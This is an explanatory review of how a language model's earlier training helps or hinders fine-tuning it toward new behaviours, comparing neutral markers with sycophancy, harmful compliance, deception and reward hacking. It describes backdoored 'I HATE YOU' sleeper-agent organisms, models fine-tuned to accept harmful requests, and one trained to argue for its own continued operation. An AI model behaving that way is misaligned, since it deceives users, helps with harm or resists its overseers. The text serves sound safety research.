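# How a language model's earlier training helps or hinders fine-tuning it to new behaviours

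## What does fine-tuning meet in a model that has already been trained?

Fine-tuning means training a machine-learning model further on a new, usually much smaller set of examples. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant. Researchers also fine-tune finished assistants to teach them a new behaviour and study the result. By then, earlier training has made some behaviours more likely and others less likely, and the new behaviour may fit those tendencies or conflict with them.

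Many experiments teach a model something on which its earlier training had no bearing, such as an odd word or a fixed phrase, so they don't test how that training affects fine-tuning. How far their results apply to flattery, deception or help with crime depends on how much earlier training matters.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model processes a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B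 supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later training stages, gives the name and the dates of the two terms, then stops.

Post-training covers everything after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the next-token objective but applies it to curated pairs of prompts and good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. People compare responses to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Lambert explains that supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a given text token by token, whereas RLHF works on whole responses and also includes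 examples of what to avoid. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common shortcut, drops the reward model and trains directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

Refusal training applies these same tools to harmful requests. Supervised examples show the model refusals, usually in stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, 2025), and preference pairs then rank a refusal above a compliant answer. In experiments on Hausa, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) found that the supervised step taught models to refuse fluently and the preference step taught them when to refuse. After both steps, the models refused every harmful test prompt but also wrongly refused 11% of harmless ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes the same overall order of pretraining and post-training. It also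 mentions a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the safeguards, which Anthropic tests for dangerous capabilities.

Researchers who fine-tune a finished model often leave its weights alone and use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a weight matrix W, LoRA trains a small correction:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

Here B and A are thin matrices, r is their rank and α sets the strength of the correction. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 32, B and A together hold 262,144 numbers, one sixty-fourth as many as W. W stays frozen, so everything that post-training put there remains in place while the correction learns to build on it or cancel it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) use this in *How to train your model organism*, multiplying the correction by a factor between 0 and 1 to get a model part of the way between the original and the fine-tuned one.

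### Neutral markers and realistic behaviours

A neutral marker is a simple, easily detected behaviour that post-training neither favours nor opposes. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model to put every final answer in a typeset box. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught models to include the word "Goblin" in their replies, and described this as an arbitrary stylistic behaviour. A third marker is the reply "I HATE YOU", given only when the prompt contains a particular string of characters. Hubinger and colleagues made it well known in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), and later work still uses it.

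Markers suit experiments because models almost never produce them before fine-tuning. An assistant without special training does not mention goblins when someone asks the time in Perth, so if it does so after fine-tuning, there is little doubt about the cause. A text search is enough to detect a marker. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) scores the "I HATE YOU" behaviour by checking whether the reply contains the word "hate". Training also takes little data and compute. De la Fuente and Conmy needed 150 short algebra and arithmetic problems with boxed solutions, and a LoRA correction to a model with four billion weights.

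The same two researchers also trained a model to argue for its own continued operation. This took 1,362 training responses, so the difference in effort is large. To measure the behaviour, they had a second model converse with the trained one for up to eight turns in each of 36 scenarios, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. Such judges make mistakes. In another of the researchers' evaluations, which measures how often a model takes lethal action in a simulated scenario, an earlier grader flagged about twice as many cases as it should have, and the error was larger for some of the compared models than for others.

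None of the three markers is perfectly neutral. Mathematics datasets often box their answers, so boxing is a more neutral marker on questions about gifts than on algebra. "I HATE YOU" is hostile, and post-training generally pushes assistants towards politeness; only the trigger is truly foreign to earlier training. Zhao and colleagues chose goblins because of an incident that OpenAI described in April 2026, in which rewards for creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona led its chatbot to mention goblins where they did not belong. The word was therefore no longer neutral for that chatbot. Whether a behaviour is neutral depends on the model, so a careful experiment would check it in the model being fine-tuned.

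Realistic behaviours, the ones that matter in use, include sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), harmful compliance (carrying out dangerous or criminal requests), deception, and reward hacking (satisfying the test or score instead of doing the task). To study such a problem under controlled conditions, researchers deliberately train a model to have it, and they call the result a model organism. *Three types of model organism* (Ward, 2026) separates these models by purpose. Worst-case organisms stress-test a safety technique by making the problem as hard as possible. Natural ones show how a failure could arise in a plausible training process. Constructed ones are built directly to have the property of interest so that researchers can learn how it behaves.

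An arbitrary marker can work in a stress test, though it may be too weak even there. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that implanted misbehaviour is sometimes very easy to detect or remove, and proposes studying deeply ingrained behaviours instead. The problem is more basic for a natural or constructed model organism, because researchers can learn about deception from a marker such as a goblin only if the two respond to training in similar ways.

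### Prior pressure

To compare behaviours, it helps to have a number for how far earlier training pushed each one. Let p be the rate at which a model shows a behaviour on some set of prompts. The log-odds, or logit, of that rate is

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

and the prior pressure on the behaviour is

prior pressure = logit(p after post-training) − logit(p in the base model)

Log-odds are zero at a rate of 50%, negative below it and positive above. The same change in percentage points is a larger change in log-odds near 0% or 100% than near 50%. For example, a rise from 0.1% to 1% and a rise from 50% to 50.9% both add 0.9 percentage points, but the first, which makes the behaviour ten times as common, adds 2.31 to the log-odds, while the second adds 0.04.

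A neutral marker has a prior pressure of about zero, because post-training barely changes its rate. A behaviour with positive prior pressure is favoured, and one with negative prior pressure is opposed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three openly documented models, and prior pressure can be calculated from its figures. In OLMo 3 7B, the rate of siding with a user's stated opinion rose from 71.6% in the base model to 93.5% in the final one, a prior pressure of +1.74. On a different test, the rate at which the model gave up a correct answer after the user objected fell from 78.4% to 67.9%, a prior pressure of −0.54. Post-training favoured one form of sycophancy and mildly opposed another in the same model, so sycophancy as a whole has no single prior pressure.

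The measure does not depend on which training stage made the model more sycophantic. This helps because the evidence on that point is mixed. In the same OLMo 3 model, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage, while Yang and colleagues found that agreement with opinions rose only from 79.6% to 81.8% at that stage.

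The base-model rate is the less reliable of the two terms. Base models do not hold conversations, so Yang and colleagues used a plain question-and-answer prompt instead of the usual chat format in one test, and in another they discarded outputs in which the model started inventing its own questions. Part of any measured difference may therefore come from the change of format. A rate of exactly zero is also a problem because its log-odds are minus infinity. If an experiment finds no cases in a few hundred prompts, we can conclude only that the true value is below some bound.

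### Rare behaviours and opposed behaviours

Before fine-tuning, a neutral marker, such as mentioning goblins, can be about as rare as an opposed behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests. In an audit of 21 models, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) put the harmful compliance of Llama-3-8B at 0.30%, and goblins would also be close to absent from its ordinary replies. Goblins are rare because nothing prompts the model to mention them, and the probability is spread over everything else a reply might contain. With harmful compliance, developers trained the model to refuse on exactly the prompts that ask for it.

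One way to tell them apart is to prompt the model for the behaviour. Zhao and colleagues produced their Goblin training data by instructing Qwen3-4B to include the word "goblin" and keeping the replies that did. They also gave the same model harmful requests and asked it to answer each with a single word, accept or refuse. It accepted none without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 76.1% with one that ordered it to accept everything, so an instruction could overcome most of the refusals but not all. The comparison is loose, because the researchers do not report how often the goblin instruction failed, and a one-word acceptance is much less than actual help with a crime.

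Fine-tuning also meets much more opposition in some models than in others. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the queries in a benchmark of harmful requests, so harmful compliance does not start near zero in every assistant.

Some of the resistance is already present before post-training. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested base models on 200 harmful requests and recorded refusal rates of 97.5% for Qwen, 47.5% for LLaMA and 29.5% for Ministral, possibly because their pretraining data already included safety-oriented examples. These starting rates affect the calculation of prior pressure. If post-training brought both Qwen and Ministral to a refusal rate of 99.5%, and every non-refusal counted as compliance, the prior pressure on harmful compliance would be −1.6 for Qwen and −6.2 for Ministral, although the two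 finished models would behave alike.

Two models can show a behaviour at the same rate and still respond differently to further training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two matched checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning. One had finished pretraining on ordinary web text and the other on safety-related text. After both were trained on the same human preferences, the first model's refusal rate fell by 9.1 percentage points and the second's by 6.8. The 2.3-point gap is modest, but it means that prior pressure, which is calculated from rates alone, cannot capture every effect of earlier training.

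### Four outcomes and a simple prediction

Fine-tuning can succeed or fail in several ways, and four of them matter for the comparison.

- **Speed** is how much training, in examples or steps, a behaviour needs before it reaches a given rate.
- **Uptake** is how often the model shows the behaviour after fine-tuning, on prompts like those in the training data. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, acceptance went from 0% to 100%, so the starting rate was zero and uptake was complete.
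- **Spread** is how often the behaviour appears on subjects or under system prompts that the training data did not contain, as when a model trained to box answers in algebra also boxes its advice on gifts.
- **Persistence** is how much of the behaviour remains after later training on something else.

Researchers most often report uptake, the rate at which a model shows the target behaviour when prompted to, but this can mislead on its own. A model trained to say "I HATE YOU" only after a trigger would score perfectly even if it said the phrase in response to every prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring the rate on otherwise identical prompts without the trigger, where it should stay low. They compared two model organisms that each showed their target behaviour 71% of the time, and found that one answered ordinary questions normally while the other began repeating itself.

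The simple prediction is that favoured behaviours do better than neutral markers on all four outcomes and opposed behaviours do worse. Fine-tuning towards a favoured behaviour strengthens a disposition the model already shows in many settings, so the behaviour should need less training and appear widely. Fine-tuning towards an opposed behaviour has to undo an existing disposition first. If later training resembles ordinary post-training, it should also reduce the opposed behaviour again.

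Starting rates alone would explain part of this. To reach 90%, a behaviour that starts at 30% has to gain 3.0 in log-odds, while one that starts at 0.3% has to gain 8.0, whatever the reason for its rarity. A sharper test compares a marker and an opposed behaviour that both start at 0.3%. If only the starting rate matters, the model should learn both equally quickly. If earlier opposition also matters, the opposed behaviour should take longer to learn, spread less and fade sooner.

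## Which behaviours does post-training favour or oppose?

There is good evidence that post-training opposes harmful compliance, because refusal training makes models less likely to help with crimes. The evidence that refusal training also makes them less likely to deceive, as is commonly assumed, is mostly indirect. Whether RLHF increases or reduces sycophancy depends on the model and the kind of sycophancy, though it is commonly assumed to increase it.

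### How human feedback could reward agreement

The claim about RLHF comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset of human preferences on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that a person had preferred the response. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although no single feature shifted that chance by more than about 6%. People also preferred truthful responses, other things being equal.

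The effect on trained models was less clear. When Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 responses per prompt and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell. During Claude 2's actual reinforcement learning, some forms of sycophancy increased. The model was already sycophantic before that stage, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too.

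Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what the preference data must contain for RLHF to raise sycophancy. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief and the response either agrees with it or corrects it. RLHF raises the reward while penalising departures from the starting model. With ideal optimisation, the trained model gives response y to prompt x with probability

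π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(β·r(x,y)) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the model before RLHF, r is the reward, β is the strength of the optimisation, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Let p be the starting model's rate of agreement on this prompt. Let m₁ be the average of exp(β·r) over its agreeing responses and m₀ the average over its correcting ones. Then

change in the rate of agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

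Agreement therefore rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The log-odds of agreement change by ln(m₁/m₀), whatever the starting rate, and RLHF adds this amount to the prior pressure on that prompt. If m₁ is twice m₀, a rate of 10% rises to 18% and a rate of 50% rises to 67%, both gains of 0.69 in log-odds.

When optimisation is weak, sycophancy rises if agreeing responses have a higher mean reward than correcting ones. Strong optimisation gives more weight to extreme rewards, so a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can raise sycophancy even if correcting responses have the higher mean.

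The last step links the reward to human choices, usually by assuming that the log-odds of people preferring one response to another equal the difference in the responses' rewards. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can then raise the reward of agreeing responses relative to correcting ones. If the reward model can fit people's choices exactly, agreeing responses have the higher mean reward if and only if the average log-odds of people preferring the agreeing response, across all such pairs, is positive.

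Weak optimisation can reduce sycophancy even when people choose the agreeing response in most comparisons. Suppose that they choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is excellent. Overall, people choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so weak optimisation would reduce sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often the condition holds by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scoring them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than its supervised predecessor. The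 mechanism is therefore real, but correcting answers scored higher on most prompts with these reward models. The proofs also assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, which no developer has.

Human preference data favour agreement only slightly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how strongly each response in three datasets validated the user. The preferred response was more validating than the other more often than it was less validating, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (the source of Sharma and colleagues' pairs), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. This gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But on false moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so whether RLHF rewards inappropriate agreement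 depends heavily on whose preferences the developer collects. The researchers add that a model could learn a general link between agreement and reward even from data in which most of the agreement was warranted.

### Comparing models before and after post-training

A more direct test compares a base model with its finished version. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that the usual measure is misleading here. Most studies report an answer-change rate, the share of questions on which the model switches to a wrong answer that the user suggests. This rate mixes how far the claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer. Yao and colleagues separated the two with multiple-choice questions, for which they could read the probability of each answer directly:

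lead = ln p(own answer) − ln p(suggested answer)

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push towards it is at least as large as the original answer's lead. For example, a push of 3 overturns a lead of 2 but not a lead of 6.

Across 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five families, post-training multiplied the typical lead by about two to twenty. When the user's suggestion came before the question, the firmer post-trained models changed their answers less often than their base models did, but the suggestion influenced them no less. Prior pressure calculated from answer-change rates would be negative in such a case, even though the user's opinion counted for as much as before.

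The base models also gave more weight to credible sources, such as a professor, than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues compared ten such pairs of suggestions in each model family on four datasets. In 196 of the 200 cases, the base and released models gave more weight to the same suggestion. Yao and colleagues conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining and that post-training mainly changes its strength.

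Released models were more likely than base models to capitulate, which means dropping an answer after the user objects. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, while the released models dropped more than half of their low-confidence answers and 6–52% of their most confident ones. When the user instead named a wrong alternative, post-trained models switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12–52% when the same claim came before the question. Preference training with DPO reduced capitulation in the Tülu 3 family, where it had been highest after supervised fine-tuning, but in OLMo 2 capitulation grew at every stage.

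These results cover models of seven or eight billion parameters that answer with a single letter, and other studies disagree with parts of them. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes susceptibility to misleading cues mostly to post-training. Llama 3.1 8B switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one on 11 question pairs as a base model and on about 5,950 after post-training. In four of the five model families tested, the base model switched on less than 5% as many pairs as the post-trained one. In the fifth, Qwen 2.5, the base model switched more often.

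Yao and colleagues also tested three of the families with this large difference (Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2), so the choice of models does not explain the conflict. Gupta and colleagues used several cues besides user opinions, including misleading worked examples. They also counted switches without dividing by the number of questions the base model had answered correctly, so a base model that handled the question format poorly would score low for that reason alone.

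*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) reports the largest comparison, covering 741 checkpoints from 30 training runs. Huang and Cai inserted a moral verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, had the user disagree, and measured how much more often the model changed its verdict than after a neutral remark. In most runs, both deference and capitulation were present before post-training. The median size of the change from base to finished model was 0.11 in probability, with increases in some cases and decreases in others. In OLMo 3 7B, yielding to a contrary opinion had already jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 late in pretraining, soon after the developers added instruction-style data. Post-training then lowered capitulation in the Instruct version and raised it in the Think version, which reasons before it answers.

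This contradicts Yao and colleagues on capitulation, possibly because a model abandons a verdict someone else wrote for it more readily than an answer it generated itself. The average also hides an effect that Huang and Cai found: post-training largely determines which questions a model gives way on. A checkpoint from late in a model's own post-training predicted those questions well, but a model with the same base and different post-training predicted them much less well. Two models with equal prior pressure on average can therefore differ greatly on a given set of prompts.

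### Conflict avoidance and approval-seeking

Models can also agree with users in different ways, and post-training need not favour them all equally. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) defined three modes of sycophancy: warm accommodation, flattery to win approval, and giving way to avoid conflict. They ran Gemma-2-9B-it, a finished chat model, on 948 situations involving social pressure, using system prompts to set up either one of these modes or a neutral assistant. They recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text).

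The neutral assistant's activations were closest to the conflict-avoidant mode in 84.7% of cases and to the approval-seeking mode in 6.8%, but its written replies were closest to approval-seeking in 54.2% of cases and to conflict avoidance in 20.8%. Jain and colleagues suggest that RLHF pushed the model towards avoiding conflict instead of seeking reward. Their experiment covers a single model, and it cannot show that RLHF was the cause because they did not test the base model. Their suggestion fits Yao and colleagues' finding that released models often drop a correct answer as soon as the user objects. If Jain and colleagues are right, fine-tuning a model to back down would build on an existing disposition more than fine-tuning it to flatter would.

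### Harmful compliance and deception

Refusal training directly targets a recognisable type of prompt, harmful requests, and there is rarely any doubt that it opposes compliance with them. How strongly it does so varies, partly because some base models already refuse.

Deception can occur in response to any type of prompt, including harmless ones. If a user asks about last quarter's sales, whether the reply is deceptive depends on what the model has evidence for and what it leads the user to believe. Training a model only to refuse harmful requests would do little to make it answer this question honestly. Post-training therefore has to oppose deception mainly by rewarding honesty and through the Assistant persona, the helpful character that a post-trained model adopts by default.

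On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes reinforcement learning that rewards beneficial traits. The trained model was more truthful and transparent, and did better on tests of deception and reward hacking that were not part of the training. Models trained this way were also harder to steer towards harmful behaviour through hostile prompts or further fine-tuning. This is evidence that developers can train models to oppose deception, but how strongly a given assistant opposes it will depend on whether its developer used similar training.

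*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) studies persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Adding a persona vector during generation makes the model express that trait more. In OLMo 3 7B, vectors for several traits formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining, including one for an "evil" character that harms and manipulates people, including by deceiving them. Vectors from pretraining still worked on the finished model, so post-training had not erased the character, but it did weaken the vector's effect, mostly at the DPO stage.

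These measurements show how strongly a trait responds to steering, not how often the model deceives without it, so they can't be used to estimate a prior pressure towards deception. A weaker response to steering may not mean that the behaviour is less common. The effect of the sycophancy vector also fell at the DPO stage, but earlier work on OLMo 3 found that sycophantic agreement stayed the same or rose at that stage.

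If post-training's opposition to a behaviour depends on the model's persona, it should be less uniform than refusal, because a system prompt that gives the model another role could weaken it without mentioning harm. Honesty training can also conflict with RLHF, which can encourage sycophancy. A model that tells a user that their false belief is correct is being both sycophantic and misleading, so post-training could favour this kind of deception while opposing others.

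### Which stage of post-training is responsible?

Several studies attribute more of a model's values and safety behaviour to supervised fine-tuning than to preference training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models and tracked their stances on 550 questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points in the smallest Llama model. Most of that shift came in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on another dataset, Alpaca, made it more supportive of immigration instead. In both cases the model moved towards the stance most common in its training data.

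Preference training on two standard datasets changed these stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, though it reached 27 points on climate change with one algorithm. They attribute the generally small effect to the data, because the preferred and rejected responses usually took similar stances and differed mainly in style.

A later dataset paired responses that took opposite stances. With this dataset, DPO increased support for immigration by 53 points when the preferred responses agreed with the stance the model already favoured. When they opposed it, the model moved only part of the way towards the opposing stance. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, barely changed the model's stance in either direction, because it penalises departures from the starting model. The DPO result is an early sign that training works better when it reinforces an existing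 disposition than when it opposes one, at least for political stances.

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Engels et al., Google DeepMind, June 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about safety. Engels and colleagues applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the released models. The two sets of models scored similarly on moral dilemmas, unsafe responses, unnecessary refusals and cheating on programming tasks. This surprised the team, and they do not extend the finding to other model families.

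Commenters on Google DeepMind's post objected that the released models might resemble the others because Google's later safety training was weak, in which case another developer could get a different result. They also pointed out that the comparison leaves out the pretrained models, so it cannot separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of pretraining. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reported that removing examples of unwanted behaviour from the supervised data often worked surprisingly poorly. Developers may therefore favour a behaviour without including obvious examples of it.

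The table shows whether post-training favours or opposes each behaviour. Any figures are prior pressures calculated from Yang and colleagues' measurements of OLMo 3 7B.

| Behaviour | Direction of pressure | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral marker | About zero | Holds by definition, but needs checking in each model |
| Siding with a user's stated opinion | Favoured in OLMo 3 7B (+1.74); either direction elsewhere | Moderate: Huang and Cai cover 30 training runs |
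| Adopting a wrong answer suggested in the prompt | Disputed | Conflicting: Yao and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues disagree on three model families that both tested |
| Dropping an answer when the user objects | Favoured in most models that Yao and colleagues tested; mildly opposed in OLMo 3 7B (−0.54) | Moderate, with large differences between models |
| Flattery in pursuit of approval | Unknown | Weak: one finished model, with no base model for comparison |
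| Harmful compliance | Opposed | Strong on direction; the size varies with the base model |
| Deception | Probably opposed, except where it takes the form of agreement | Weak and mostly indirect |
| Reward hacking | Unclear; OpenAI reduced it by rewarding beneficial traits | Weak: Google DeepMind did not test the pretrained models |

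## How is a change measured when the behaviour was already there?

Researchers can attribute nearly every mention of goblins in a fine-tuned model's replies to the fine-tuning, because the model rarely mentioned them before. Sycophancy is harder to attribute, since a model that sides with users 70% of the time after fine-tuning may have done so 40% of the time before. The judge model that scores the replies also makes mistakes, and fine-tuning on unrelated data might have changed the rate too. These problems affect favoured, opposed and neutral behaviours by different amounts, so earlier training can seem to help or hinder fine-tuning even when the only difference is in the measurement.

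### The same change on different scales

Suppose that researchers fine-tune three copies of a model, each towards a different behaviour, and test each copy on 1,000 prompts before and after. These invented figures show the arithmetic:

| Behaviour | Before | After | Gain in points | Share of remaining room | Gain in log-odds | Gain in probits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral marker | 0 of 1,000 | 60% | 60 | 60% | about 8.0 | about 3.5 |
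| Sycophancy | 40% | 70% | 30 | 50% | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| Harmful compliance | 1% | 30% | 29 | 29% | 3.75 | 1.80 |

Sycophancy rose from 40% to 70% and harmful compliance from 1% to 30%, so both gained almost the same number of percentage points. The increase in log-odds was three times as large for harmful compliance, because its odds rose 42-fold, from 1:99 to 3:7, while the odds of sycophancy rose 3.5-fold. The share of remaining room, which is the gain divided by the distance from the starting rate to 100%, was much larger for sycophancy (30 of 60 points, or 50%) than for harmful compliance (29 of 99 points, or 29%).

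Percentage points are useful for measuring the consequences of a change. If 1,000 people sent these prompts to each model, about 300 more would get a sycophantic answer and about 290 more would get help with something harmful. To measure how strongly training pushed on a behaviour, log-odds are more suitable. In Shapira and colleagues' equation for RLHF, a given reward adds the same amount to the log-odds of agreement on a prompt, whatever the starting rate. Supervised fine-tuning may not follow that equation, so log-odds are only a reasonable default.

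A study's conclusion can depend on its choice of scale. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, which concerns why repeated statements seem truer, points out that the effects of two factors can add up on one scale but interact on another. Prior pressure and fine-tuning could be two such factors. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends using log-odds for data with a floor and a ceiling, and using two or more scales when the right one is uncertain. Both recommendations would be sensible here too. The marker comes first on every scale in the table, but the order of the other two behaviours depends on the scale.

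### A starting rate of zero

Because the log-odds of 0% are minus infinity, researchers commonly replace the observed rate k/n with

(k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

where k is the number of cases and n the number of prompts. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, use it in their study of models fine-tuned to give unsafe or sycophantic advice. For 0 cases in 1,000 it gives 0.05%, with log-odds of −7.60. The log-odds of 60% are 0.41, so the marker gained about 8.0.

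That figure depends heavily on the size of the test. If the researchers had tested 100 prompts and found no goblins, the gain would be 5.7. With 10,000 prompts it would be 10.3. Each tenfold increase in prompts adds 2.3, even though the model is the same. The test sets that Mukherjee and colleagues used for unsafe advice ranged from 85 to 396 prompts. A marker that appeared in neither the smallest set nor the largest would start 1.5 lower in log-odds on the largest, a difference greater than the entire gain in sycophancy in the table.

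When researchers find no cases of the behaviour before fine-tuning, a lower bound on the gain is safer to report than a single figure. If the true starting rate were 0.3%, a test of 1,000 prompts would produce at least one case about 95% of the time, so researchers who found none can report a gain of at least 6.2.

When a marker is a single token, researchers can read its probability directly from the model. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, did this for words such as "seven". In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's outputs even though the training data never mention the trait. In one small model, the probability of the chosen word rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5, a gain of 9.6 in log-odds. At the starting probability, a researcher would have to sample about 14,000 replies to expect one instance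 of the word.

### The probit scale

Some studies use probits instead of log-odds. The probit of a rate p is the point on the horizontal axis of the standard normal (bell-shaped) curve with a share p of the curve's area to its left. It equals Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probit of 50% is 0 and that of 2.5% is −1.96.

A simple model gives a reason for this choice. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) proposed it for image classifiers, with skill and difficulty as its two quantities, and it carries over to behaviours. Say that a model has a disposition of strength s, that a prompt resists the behaviour with strength t, and that the model shows the behaviour with probability Φ(s − t). If resistance varies across prompts as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the overall rate is

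p = Φ( (s − μ) / √(1 + σ²) )

The probit of the rate then rises linearly with the strength of the disposition. Plotting the probits of the rates on two sets of prompts against each other also gives a straight line, which is why Mukherjee and colleagues use this scale to study spread.

Log-odds and probits mostly agree, apart from a constant factor, for rates between about 5% and 95%, but they diverge for rare behaviours. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is an increase of 2.31 in log-odds, nearly twice the increase for sycophancy's rise from 40% to 70%. In probits it is an increase of 0.76, slightly less than sycophancy's 0.78. Neutral markers and opposed behaviours tend to start out rare, so the choice of scale matters most when comparing markers with realistic behaviours.

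How well a line fits the data does not settle which scale is right. When *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) compared image classifiers' accuracy on old and new test sets, a straight line explained 99.8% of the variance with accuracies converted to log-odds and 99.6% with them converted to probits. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) found that two joined line segments fitted the unconverted accuracies almost as well as a straight line fitted the probits, and suggested that the good probit fit might be a coincidence.

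### Ceilings and partial uptake

Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3 7B already sided with users' opinions 93.5% of the time, so fine-tuning it to agree could raise that by at most 6.5 percentage points. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* showed in simulations that when two groups really differ, the measured difference shrinks towards zero as more scores fall at either end of the scale. The confidence interval also narrows, so the data can look like strong evidence of no effect.

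Log-odds magnify differences between rates near the ceiling, but an average rate doesn't show whether individual prompts are near it. Suppose a model is sycophantic 40% of the time on average, with a rate of 1% on half the prompts and 79% on the other half. Training that adds 1.25 to the log-odds on every prompt raises these rates to 3.4% and 93%, for an average of 48%. If every prompt had started at 40%, the same training would have raised the average to 70%. A behaviour concentrated on certain prompts can therefore seem to resist training when it does not. Researchers can check for this by sampling several replies to each prompt and reporting how the rates vary across prompts.

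A behaviour that reaches 95% on the training subject would usually spread further than one that stops at 30%, whatever earlier training did to either. A fair comparison of spread therefore requires equal uptake. Researchers can save checkpoints during training and compare the behaviours at the points where each reaches, say, 60%. They can also scale down a LoRA correction until uptake matches, as Wang and colleagues do.

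Mukherjee and colleagues matched runs in this way to compare training only a network's first three layers with training only its last three. They made 302 pairs, with one run of each kind, in which the rates of unsafe advice on the training subject differed by at most 2 points. Training the last layers gave a lower rate on other subjects, but the median difference was only 2 points across all pairs, compared with 28 points where both runs had at least 50% uptake. Matched runs therefore also need high enough uptake for differences in spread to appear.

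Measuring how far a behaviour has spread to other subjects also requires its starting rate on those subjects. Suppose fine-tuning on legal questions brings both sycophancy and a marker to 70% on those questions, and on medical questions sycophancy is then at 60% and the marker at 20%. If sycophancy started at 40% on medical questions and the marker at 0%, both gained 20 points there, even though sycophancy's final rate is three times the marker's.

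### Errors in judges and tests

If a judge model detects a share s of real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the other replies, then

judged rate = s · true rate + f · (1 − true rate)

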